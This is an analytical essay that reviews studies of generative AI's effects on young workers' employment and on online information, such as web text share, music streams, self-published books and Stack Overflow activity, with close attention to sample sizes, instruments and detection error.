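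People who move to less exposed jobs can still be worse off. A graduate who works in a shop instead of becoming an analyst probably earns less and misses the training that leads to better jobs. If enough people do this, they may also hold down pay for everyone who works in shops. These losses are also diffuse harms, but a count of jobs does not include them.

### Why national surveys show less

In the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024 in the most exposed fifth of jobs relative to the least exposed fifth. The 95 percent interval runs from −5.5 to +1.1. In the payroll data, the gap over the same period was 13.2 points.

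The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs in professional, information and financial services is similar in the two sources, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. The sources differ most for education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did better than unexposed ones in the survey but slightly worse in the payroll data.

Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents. Counting them without weights doubles the survey's gap to 4.7 points. The rest probably reflects which firms use ADP. Few firms in the ADP sample have under 10 employees, and young people whom larger firms turned away may have found work at small or new ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the size of the divergence seems specific to their sample and warn against applying it to the whole economy.

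### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer students. They focused on June, July and August because graduates look for their first jobs then, and unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They also thought 2026 might be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough for an effect to show.

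Unemployment among young graduates did not spike. It rose in June and eased in July and August, as in earlier years, and did not increase significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added the "sidelined unemployed", who want a job but have not searched recently enough to count in the official rate. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment was related to the availability of remote work.

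At first sight this contradicts the payroll study, but the two differ in almost every respect.

| | Payroll study | Fairlie and Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Number of jobs in exposed occupations, relative to others | Unemployment rate |
| People | Full-time workers aged 22 to 25, with or without degrees | Graduates aged 22 to 25 who have left education |
| Source | Payroll records of ADP's client firms | National household survey |
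| Starting point | November 2022 | The four previous summers |

The choice of outcome matters because a graduate who takes a shop job instead of an exposed one lowers exposed employment without raising unemployment. Both studies cover the same age range, but the payroll study includes people without degrees, and exposure made a clearer difference in jobs that few graduates do. That difference also affects one of Fairlie and Wu's comparison groups. If AI is reducing the hiring of young receptionists and clerks without degrees, comparing graduates with them understates the harm to both groups.

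The choice of starting point may matter most. If AI has been reducing hiring since 2023, the summers of 2023 to 2025 already include much of the harm, and comparing 2026 with them measures only the most recent part of it. In the payroll study, the gap widened from 15 to 19 percent in the year to June 2026. Exposed jobs make up 57 percent of young people's jobs in that sample, so the widening amounts to about 2 percent of all their jobs, or less if some of those people found other work.

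The survey may not detect a change of that size. Suppose it reaches 3,000 independent graduates in the labour force each summer, and 8 percent of them are unemployed. Comparing one summer with the previous four then gives a standard error of about 0.55 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 1.6 points by the 2.8 rule. If half the people who missed out on exposed jobs found other work, unemployment would rise by about 1.1 points, and the survey would fail to detect that rise about half the time. Comparing graduates with a second group would add more noise. These sample sizes are my assumptions, and the true power is probably lower because the survey interviews many of the same people in consecutive months.

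The survey is much too small to study single occupations. It includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a given month. Chance alone would typically change a count of 35 by about 17 percent, which is close to the whole gap in the payroll data.

So Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment in 2026, of the kind some executives had predicted. It is weak evidence on whether there has been a slow decline of the size seen in the payroll data. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined the same survey with data on job openings and found that the rates at which people find jobs and switch between them had fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others. This less reassuring result fits a hiring slowdown in exposed occupations.

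The level of unemployment is harder to interpret than the change. In June 2026 the rate was 5.7 percent for graduates aged 22 to 27 and 4.1 percent for all workers, according to New York Fed figures quoted by OPB. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the rise. The rise in both groups is a sensible objection to the idea that AI mainly hurts graduates. It is a weaker objection to the idea that AI has any effect, because some exposed jobs don't require a degree and graduates who can't find office work compete for jobs that don't need one.

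*AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, introduced an early indicator of AI's effects in Germany. Employment of young people starting their careers is falling in highly exposed occupations, while overall employment is stable. The mix of firms that use ADP cannot explain a German result, so the pattern is less likely to come from a quirk of the American sample. The result does much less to separate AI from other explanations. The European Central Bank also raised interest rates steeply from July 2022, German offices also moved to remote work during the pandemic, and hiring slowdowns affect young people first in any country.

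## Following the workers and firms that adopted AI

Two bookkeepers have the same exposure score even if only one of their employers has bought any AI. Researchers who know which employer has it can run a sharper test by comparing the two firms. If high interest rates caused the slump in young people's hiring, it should appear at both firms, whereas a slump caused by AI should appear mainly at the firm that adopted it.

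This approach has a selection problem, because firms and workers decide for themselves whether to adopt AI. Schroeder and Lodefalk (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, linked surveys of Danish firms to employment records and found that larger firms adopt AI more often, and that firms using generative AI tend to employ a larger share of university graduates from outside science and engineering. These firms might have hired differently from others even without AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a European study, shows how much selection can matter. Occupations with more AI use also have a larger share of workers who say technology has changed their tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But when the study uses an instrument for adoption, it finds no clearly detectable effect on the tasks workers gained or lost.

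### Asking workers what AI did to them

The simplest approach is to ask workers how AI has affected their jobs. In *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, the sociologist Dixon (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 employed Americans that he commissioned from the polling firm YouGov between 30 July and 4 August 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6 percent had found a job of a kind that did not exist before AI, and about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or advancement. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few reported a loss.

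Three percent of the sample is about 38 people, and sampling error alone gives an interval from 2 to 4 percent. Another 3 to 4 percent answered "not sure" to each question, and Dixon concedes that workers can hardly know whether AI was to blame. Careless answers also matter when the true figure is small. If 4 percent of respondents picked "yes", "no" or "not sure" at random, their false yeses would make up 1.3 percent of all answers. Still, 3 percent of the roughly 160 million employed Americans would be nearly 5 million people.

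The sample also left out everyone without a job. With unemployment at 4.1 percent, this probably has a limited effect. Even if a quarter of the unemployed had lost their last job to AI, including them would raise the 3 percent figure to only about 4 percent.

The bigger gap is jobs that employers never advertised. Suppose an insurer that used to take on 20 trainees every autumn takes on 14. Its staff truthfully answer no because none of them lost a job, and so do the six people who would have got the other places, because they never saw an advert. The survey misses all six lost jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced the gap in young people's employment mainly to hiring, which Dixon's question cannot capture. Gains are easier to see. A worker who wins a promotion because of her AI skills will report it, but the colleague who would otherwise have got it has nothing to report.

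Workers' fears are a poor substitute for this missing information. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker puts their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. That is more than ten times the yearly rate of loss that Dixon's respondents reported.

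Managers are better placed than workers to judge AI's effect on employment, since they know how many people they meant to hire. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports the answers of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia to the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Of their firms, 69 percent used AI, and the executives reported small effects so far on employment and productivity. But each executive knows only about their own firm, and still has to guess what it would have done without AI.

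### Danish chatbot users and their pay records

By linking a survey to official records, researchers can track the pay of people who report using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* in Denmark, where the national statistics office can write to every resident's digital mailbox. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Each round brought about 25,000 complete replies, and the second covered 7,000 workplaces. They could then match the replies to monthly tax records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

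Only about 22 percent of people responded, so those who did may differ from those who did not. To test whether people who need more persuading differ from the rest, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the reward for taking part. Their findings held for people who needed more persuading too.

One study compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than non-users at workplaces without such encouragement, and other users earned 4 percent more. These gaps existed before ChatGPT was released, so a single year of data could have made them look like an effect of AI. After November 2022, users' earnings, hours and hourly wages did not change relative to those of non-users. The 95 percent interval rules out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. The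 result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved over an hour a day.

An earlier version of the study, titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects above 1 percent, according to a report that FlowingData (2025) quoted. The newer bound is looser, and even 2 percent is not negligible for a diffuse harm. The 11 occupations account for about 20 percent of all Danish earnings, so a 2 percent loss for everyone in them would equal about 0.4 percent of the country's earnings.

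The bound also depends on how the model treats trends. The 2 percent figure comes from a model that gives users their own time trend, fitted over the whole period. If chatbots changed pay gradually, the trend would absorb part of the change. This seems to have happened with occupation switching, the one outcome that changed. Month by month, users were increasingly likely to have switched, and by December 2024 they worked more in their latest occupation than non-users did, by about 4 percent of a full-time job. The model with the trend estimates only 1.3 percent, partly because it averages over the year. Without the trend, the bound on pay is 3 percent, which is probably the safer figure. But users' pay was already rising slightly faster than other people's before 2022, which could hide a small loss.

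Humlum and Vestergaard mention two possible explanations for the switching result. Chatbots may help people move into new occupations, or people who are new to an occupation may have more use for a chatbot.

The sample included only people working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so the comparison of users and non-users leaves out, for example, a journalist who lost her job in 2023 and now drives a bus. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also followed everyone who had worked at these workplaces before chatbots arrived, including those who had since left. Hours changed no differently for people from workplaces that encouraged chatbots than for people from workplaces that didn't.

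### Young workers at workplaces that encouraged chatbots

Early-career employment has fallen in several Danish occupations exposed to AI, as it has in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard checked whether workplaces that encouraged chatbot use were responsible. They found that the early-career share of jobs had not fallen more at these workplaces than at others, and ruled out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point.

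About 43 percent of workplaces encourage chatbots, so an effect of at most 0.33 points at those workplaces would lower the overall early-career share by at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). That share fell by 0.6 points, from about 8 percent, so AI could explain at most a quarter of the decline.

That calculation wrongly assumes that the other workplaces were free of AI. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers had used them at work, compared with 76 percent where employers encouraged them. The comparison is therefore between workplaces with more and less use, and the difference is only 35 percentage points. Suppose the harm to young workers is proportional to the share of staff who have used a chatbot.

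1. The largest effect the data allow is 0.33 points for 35 points of use, or about 0.94 points for going from no use to universal use.
2. Average use across both kinds of workplace is roughly 56 percent.
3. Chatbots could then have cut the early-career share by up to 0.94 × 0.56, or about 0.5 points.

That would be most of the decline. Counting only daily users, who made up 18 and 7 percent of staff, gives about 0.35 points. The best estimate is still zero, and nothing here suggests that chatbots caused the decline. But the Danish data rule out much less than the quarter suggests.

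The records also do not cover the most recent widening of the American gap. They stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents that carry out whole tasks were in wide use.

### Contract dates as an instrument for adoption

Humlum and Vestergaard rely on adopters and non-adopters having followed similar paths before ChatGPT, but large companies that later bought AI for programmers were already on a different path from those that did not. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 firms that were already paying GitHub to manage their code and that together employ 38 percent of American programmers. In January 2023 GitHub began selling these firms Copilot, an assistant that suggests and explains code, and 62 percent had bought it by mid-2025.

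The firms that later adopted Copilot had hired heavily in the 2021 boom and slowed their hiring sharply in 2022, so the usual comparisons give contradictory answers.

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Each adopter before and after its own adoption | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Adopters against never-adopters, before and after ChatGPT | −10.1% | +6.7% |
| Firms a year past their contract review against firms still waiting for one | −7.6% | −1.6% (not significant) |

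The second row could support a headline that AI destroys jobs or one that it creates them. Both numbers result from the boom, because hiring fell from an unusual peak and the people hired at that peak were still on the payroll.

The third row uses the date of a firm's GitHub contract review as an instrument. In a large company, the legal, security and purchasing departments must approve a new tool, and they already meet when the GitHub contract comes up for review. GitHub had scheduled these reviews before Copilot went on sale to companies, so a firm with a review in February 2023 had an early chance to buy Copilot for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. Before their review, firms that had not yet adopted Copilot did so at a steady rate of about 4 percent a month, and the rate jumped at the review. A year later, firms past their review were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot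 than firms still waiting.

Dividing the change in hiring by the change in adoption gives the effect on hiring at firms that adopted because of the review. The change in hiring is −0.079 on a logarithmic scale and the change in adoption is 0.193, so the effect is −0.41, a fall of about 34 percent. The estimate from quarterly data is a 29 percent fall, but its interval runs from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. The undivided change in hiring is more certain, but its interval, from a fall of about 14 percent to a fall of less than 1 percent, only just excludes zero.

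The pattern across jobs is more convincing than the average. Most of the fall was in hiring of junior software engineers, which dropped by about 40 percent among firms that adopted AI because of the review. Hiring of experienced engineers held steady, as did hiring of juniors in technical jobs that involve little coding. Advertised technical vacancies fell by 14 percent, and the firms did not lose or dismiss more people than before. As with the insurer's missing trainees, the fall came from people not being hired, so hardly anyone who already worked at these firms would have had a job loss to report.

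Raymond and Dillon tested whether contract reviews just coincide with annual budget cuts. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on hiring, but that check covers only two quarters after each review. The effect they report appeared mostly in the third and fourth quarters, so the check could have missed a slow budget effect. Their better check is that hiring of accountants, which a general squeeze would also have reduced, did not fall after the reviews. The researchers got the purchase records because Microsoft owns GitHub and employs Dillon. Microsoft also sells Copilot.

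These results conflict less with the Danish ones than they appear to. The firms had an average of 823 technical staff and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6 percent fall in hiring is 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 0.16 percent of staff. The Danish study rules out only changes in monthly job creation and destruction above 0.5 percent of employment, so it could not have detected a fall that small. The 29 percent estimate for adopters equals about 0.6 percent of staff, slightly above the Danish limit, but it covers only technical staff, while the Danish figure also covers teachers and clerks.

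### When the junior share falls without junior losses

A firm that adopts AI may become more productive and grow, which raises its demand for all kinds of worker. AI may also take over some tasks from particular kinds of worker or give them new ones. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) built a model that separates these two effects and applied it to 1.25 billion job adverts and 154 million employment records from 41 countries.

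Suppose a firm has 100 senior and 50 junior workers. Higher productivity raises demand for both groups by 6 percent. New tasks raise demand for seniors by another 4 percent, while AI takes over tasks worth 6 percent of the juniors' work. The firm ends up with about 110 seniors and 50 juniors. The junior share falls from 33 to 31 percent, so a study that looked only at shares would report harm to juniors, even though the firm employs as many of them as before. Still, there would be three more junior jobs if AI had raised productivity without taking over any of the juniors' tasks.

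Chandar and Klein Teeselink found roughly this pattern. To avoid selection effects, they compared foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI with similar affiliates of other companies. The junior share of employment fell at the adopters' affiliates, mostly because senior employment grew. They report suggestive evidence of modest growth in total employment and modest productivity gains.

Separating the two effects requires assumptions from the model, because the data provide only two numbers, the changes in senior and junior jobs, while the theory has three unknowns, one for productivity and one for each group's tasks. The adoption measure is also biased towards growing firms, because a firm counts as an adopter only if it advertises jobs involving generative AI, and firms that are hiring tend to be growing. Comparing affiliates should reduce this bias, but a parent company that is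 doing well may expand abroad with or without AI.

French evidence also shows a change in who gets hired but little change in total employment. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported for the Banque de France in October 2026 that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations exposed to AI. Departures fell too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. If a firm of 1,000 people normally gains and loses 100 a year, and both numbers fall to 80, it still has 1,000 people. But it hires 20 fewer people a year, and the people who needed those jobs were mostly not yet employed.

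The total is therefore a poor measure of this harm. The comparison is also less clear because many firms that do not use AI intensively still use it. Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67 percent of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026.

### Losses at competitors and jobs that went elsewhere

Losses outside the adopting firms can widen the gap between adopters and non-adopters, narrow it or leave it alone, depending on how they arise.

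If adopters take business from rivals, the rivals' losses show up as a gain for the adopters. The Danish result limits how much of this could have happened. Suppose the 43 percent of workplaces that encourage chatbots had grown by 1 percent entirely at the expense of the others. The others would have shrunk by about 0.75 percent, leaving a gap of 1.75 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out a gap in hours above 2 percent, so simple transfers between the two groups can't have moved much more than 1 percent of the adopters' work. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used firms' old recruiting ties with universities as an instrument and concluded that growth at adopting firms makes up for lower demand in exposed occupations. That growth offsets the losses if it came from new customers, but only moves them to other firms if it came from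 rivals.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters shows no effect when AI hurts both equally. Suppose shopkeepers start writing their own leaflets with a chatbot, and marketing agencies lose a tenth of their work whether or not they use chatbots themselves. A comparison of agencies that use chatbots with those that don't would find no difference. It would also miss hiring freezes by firms that expect AI to improve, as Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge. They argue that adopters can harm others only if the adopters' own employment or pay changes, so a null result for adopters implies little spillover. That reasoning works for poaching and for competition between firms, but not for the leaflets, where the customers adopted AI.

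The better evidence is that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20 percent share of all Danish hours and earnings, which makes a large loss across them unlikely. But a 2 percent loss of work across those occupations would lower the share only from 20 to about 19.7 percent, and the share could also stay steady while work shifted from younger to older workers.

The Copilot study has the opposite problem, because people whom one firm turns down may go to a firm in the comparison group. That would inflate the gap, just as young people moving to less exposed jobs could in the payroll data. The average firm hired about 55 technical workers a quarter before Copilot, and the estimate implies 51 after a review, but some of the other four may have gone to firms still waiting for their review. Raymond and Dillon accept that their estimates do not describe the whole economy and name smaller employers as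 one place rejected candidates may have gone. The firms in their data are on average 47 years old with over 8,000 staff, so a programmer who joins a start-up drops out of the data.

Cheaper remote help might have led these companies to move programming jobs to India, their main offshore base. Raymond and Dillon could test this one destination directly, by comparing hiring in India with hiring in the companies' home countries. They found no shift towards India. If anything, hiring slowed more there. The comparison covers only the companies' own employees. If a bank replaces an outside contractor in Bangalore with Copilot for routine code, the comparison misses the jobs lost at the contractor.

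Denmark's registers cover the whole economy, so in principle researchers could follow people wherever they went. But firm-level studies link people to AI through their employers, and a graduate whom nobody hired has no employer whose AI adoption researchers could look up.

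## Tracking web traffic, online contributions and AI-written text

Unlike employment, which payroll files and tax registers record, how well informed people are is not recorded anywhere. To find out whether AI is harming the information ecosystem, researchers have to count something else, such as visits to a website, and argue that it is a proxy for knowledge, accuracy or trust.

Until recently, few researchers had tried to measure generative AI's effects on the information environment. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 86 articles and reports on these harms for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Just over a third expressed fear that AI would undermine democratic decisions, but only nine claimed to measure any impact. All nine used surveys or one-off lab experiments, for example asking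 people to tell AI-made content from human-made content. Most of the studies below appeared after that review, and they follow whole platforms over time.

"Harm to the information ecosystem" is too broad to measure, but researchers can count several of its parts.

| Outcome | What researchers count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to original sources | Page views, clicks from search results | What readers learned from the answer they got instead |
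| Volunteer contributions | Questions, answers, edits | Whether anyone would have used the missing ones |
| Text and music made by AI | Share of pages, titles or uploads | How much of it anyone reads or hears |
| Variety and accuracy | Similarity between texts, false statements | Whether readers believe the false statements |
| Public trust | Answers to repeated surveys | What changed people's minds |

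### Counting AI text without judging any document

Software that labels single documents as human or AI often makes mistakes. Estimating the share of AI text in a large collection is easier, because the errors on individual documents matter less if researchers know how often they occur. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, a study of peer reviews at AI conferences, skipped the labels altogether. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) treats a collection as a mixture of human and AI writing, and works out the proportions from word frequencies:

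1. Researchers collect text that people certainly wrote, such as reviews from before ChatGPT, and calculate the share of sentences that contain each word.
2. They have a language model write texts of the same kind and calculate the same shares.
3. They find the mixture of the two that best fits the new collection.

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of sentence *x* under the human word frequencies and *Q*(*x*) its probability under the AI ones. If AI wrote a fraction α of the sentences, the probability of seeing *x* is (1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*). The estimate is the value of α that makes the whole collection most probable.

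As a one-word example, suppose "delve" appears in 0.1 percent of human sentences and 2.1 percent of AI sentences, and in 50 of a collection's 10,000 sentences. If α is the share of sentences written by AI, the expected percentage containing "delve" is 0.1 + 2.0α. Setting this equal to the observed 0.5 percent gives α = 0.2, so AI wrote about 20 percent of the sentences, although the calculation doesn't identify which ones. Chance would typically move a count of 50 by about 7, which shifts the estimate by 3.5 percentage points. The full method reduces this error by using many words.

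Analyzing more sentences does not correct the error if the assumed word frequencies are wrong. In the table, the method's assumed frequencies stay at 0.1 and 2.1 percent while the true frequencies vary.

| What has changed | Sentences with "delve" | Estimated AI share | True AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | 20% | 20% |
| These writers use the word in 0.3% of their own sentences | 0.3% | 10% | 0% |
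| People have picked up the word from AI and use it in 0.2% | 0.5% | 20% | 16% |
| Newer models use it in only 1.1% | 0.5% | 20% | 40% |

Researchers often borrow word frequencies from a similar collection of texts. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) took them from biology preprints and applied them to published biomedical papers. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) measured how much a shared baseline distorts the results by comparing it with separate human baselines for each country and field. According to *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), the method's error was below 3.5 percent in earlier tests, and proofreading with AI raised the estimate only slightly. But tests on texts of known origin can't show how people and models will write two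 years later.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that AI wrote or substantially changed about 18 percent of the text in American financial complaints by August 2024, compared with a false-positive level of 1.5 percent before ChatGPT. The share was about 24 percent for press releases on one wire service and 14 percent for United Nations press releases. In all three, the share grew quickly in 2023 and slowly afterwards. Liang and colleagues suggested that growth slowed because most people who wanted to use AI were already doing so, or because newer models had become harder to detect.

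Later word counts give some support to the second explanation. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, tracked 27 words and phrases typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on web pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between 2024 and 2026, their frequency stayed at about 26 per 10,000 words, while the share of .com pages that an AI detector flagged rose from 3.8 to 9.4 percent. Counting those words alone would have suggested that AI writing had stopped spreading.

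### A tenth of English pages or a third

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most careful estimate for the web as a whole, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month, and estimated that 24 percent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, with an interval from 22.9 to 24.4. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that, so the web shows no sign of a plateau.

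Visokay and colleagues labeled each page with detectors, then corrected the total for the detectors' errors. Suppose a detector catches 72 percent of AI pages, wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones and flags 20 percent of a collection. If *s* is the true AI share, then 0.72*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*) = 0.20, so *s* is about 22 percent. To find the false-positive rate, they ran the detectors on pages from before 2022, where nearly every flag had to be a mistake. The main detector flagged 4.5 percent of the English pages and 28.5 percent of the bilingual ones, so a raw count of flags would be badly wrong.

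The share of AI pages that a detector misses is harder to measure, because nobody knows which of today's pages AI wrote. On test collections of English text, the main detector caught between 66 and 100 percent of AI writing. In the example above, that range alone would put the true share between 16 and 25 percent. Visokay and colleagues get a much narrower interval by combining two detectors and assuming that their mistakes are unrelated. But their own check found that the two detectors tended to miss the same AI texts, which biases the estimate downwards. Their model also ignores most of the similarity between pages on the same site. The real uncertainty is probably several times larger than the published interval.

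A comparison with work by Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center supports this. They ran the same main detector on English pages from the same archive and found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English pages a month later was 33 percent. Correcting the Pew figure for the detector's 72 percent catch rate and the 1 percent of pages it flagged before ChatGPT raises it only to about 13 percent. Most of the remaining gap must come from where each team set the detector's cut-off, how much AI editing they counted, and which pages they included. Both teams found a steep rise, but their 2026 estimates differ by a factor of three.

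### What people listen to and buy

Archive samples count every page equally, regardless of how many people read it. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six groups by how central they are in the network of links. About 12 percent of pages on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, contained AI text, compared with 28 percent on the least central ones, which include the sites of dog walkers and pizza restaurants. The two least central groups accounted for nearly four fifths of the total increase. People probably encounter less AI text than the 24 percent figure suggests, although links are only a rough guide to what people read.

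The gap between supply and consumption is much larger in music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks made up only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of streams of such tracks were fraudulent, meaning they were played artificially to collect royalties. If 85 percent were still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music would be between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams.

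Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and refuses to pay for fraudulent streams, so its figures describe a service that resists AI music. Another service might divide royalties by share of streams and miss the fraud. If AI tracks had 2 percent of streams there and 85 percent of those were fake, every musician would lose 1.7 percent of their income from that service to fraud. No musician would notice the loss, but the total could be large.

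AI-generated music can reach most listeners even if it makes up a tiny share of listening. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. In a survey for Deezer in eight countries, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. But if one track in a thousand were AI-generated, 57 percent of people with 850 tracks would have at least one by chance. Deezer also sells its detection software, which gives it a reason to publish the more striking figure.

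Sales of AI-written books can start low and rise later. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI-text detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon. In a fifth of them, more than a quarter of the text appeared to be AI-written. These books earned only 12 percent of sales around their launch, but their share of all observed sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026.

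Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that this flood of books reduces what every author earns. Their sample contains only books published since January 2023, so each later quarter includes more old titles, which sell less. This makes it misleading to compare revenue per title across quarters, which fell by more than half in three years as the number of titles selling grew 19-fold and revenue only 9-fold. A better comparison covers the same period around each book's launch, up to 90 days after publication. By that measure, revenue per book for novels with no AI text fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres and rose in the eighth, fantasy and horror, which AI reached last. Eight genres is a small sample, and a boom in human self-publishing could also have lowered revenue per book, but the pattern is what dilution would produce.

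### Variety and accuracy

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, studied the content of new English-language websites, using monthly samples from the Internet Archive for August 2022 to May 2025. By the end of that period, a detector classified about 35 percent of the sampled sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The researchers then tested whether the web changed more in months with more AI text.

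| Feared change | Correlation with the AI share | Americans who agree it is happening |
|---|---|---|
| Less variety in ideas | 0.47 (significant) | 61% |
| More false statements | −0.19 (not significant) | 75% |
| More uniform style | 0.24 (not significant) | 83% |

Dolezal and colleagues conclude that public fears of "truth decay" go beyond the evidence. That is true, but their test had little chance of confirming those fears. With 33 monthly samples, the 2.8 rule implies that a true correlation must be about 0.47 to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. Averaging over all new sites also shrinks the effect. Suppose 5 percent of statements on human-written sites are false and 6 percent on AI-written ones. When AI's share of new sites goes from zero to 35 percent, the overall rate rises only from 5 to 5.35 percent. Across the whole web, that would add a large number of false statements,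 and this design would miss the increase.

The finding on variety has a different weakness, because the AI share rose through almost the whole period, so anything else that changed steadily after 2022 would also correlate with it. Comparing sites directly avoids this problem, and AI-written sites were about a third more similar to each other than other sites were (0.070 versus 0.053). Both scores are close to zero, so two random websites still have little in common. Petitions on Change.org also became more alike once users had an AI writing tool.

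### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Volunteers built much of the web's reference material, and chatbots give people less reason to ask them questions. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared Stack Overflow, where programmers have asked each other questions in public since 2008, with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. The paper used Stack Overflow's Russian version and a Chinese equivalent because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China, and two mathematics sites because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics.

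After ChatGPT's release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 16 percent relative to the other sites, with an interval of 5 to 25 percent. The fall reached about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by about 11 percent, which was not significant at the 5 percent level.

The comparison sites are sensible choices, but each has flaws. Russians and Chinese could reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which would make the estimated loss too small. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may also have changed how many programmers used the Russian site. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers shortly after ChatGPT came out, and deleting them would lower its count of posts. Stack Overflow is also the only treated site, so the study cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that affected it that winter.

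### Declines that began before ChatGPT

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow were already falling before ChatGPT's release, from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, or by roughly 7,000 a year. On that trend, there would have been about 56,500 six months after the release. There were about 40,000, or 29 percent fewer. The earlier decline therefore explains only a small part of the drop, and the timing makes the rest hard to attribute to anything but ChatGPT.

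Other platforms show no such break. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical advice, such as legal or technical help, with 90 hobby communities. The table lists their result alongside most of the earlier estimates they collected.

| Platform | Compared with | Change in posts |
|---|---|---|
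| Stack Overflow | Other question-and-answer sites | −16%, reaching −25% |
| Stack Overflow | Other parts of Stack Overflow | −14% |
| 17 Reddit advice communities | The same communities a year earlier | −8% |
| Reddit developer communities | The same communities a year earlier | No decline |
| 26 Reddit advice communities | 90 hobby communities in the same months | +5% |

To check whether their method produced false effects, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates on which nothing had happened. Different types of community were diverging so fast that these placebo dates yielded "effects" as large as the published ones. Communities for idle curiosity, where people ask things like what an odd object is, had 18 percent fewer posts after ChatGPT than expected from the hobby communities (*p* = 0.002). But they had already been shrinking by about 18 percent a year. A researcher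 who looked only at 2022 and 2023 would have found strong but misleading evidence that ChatGPT had caused harm.

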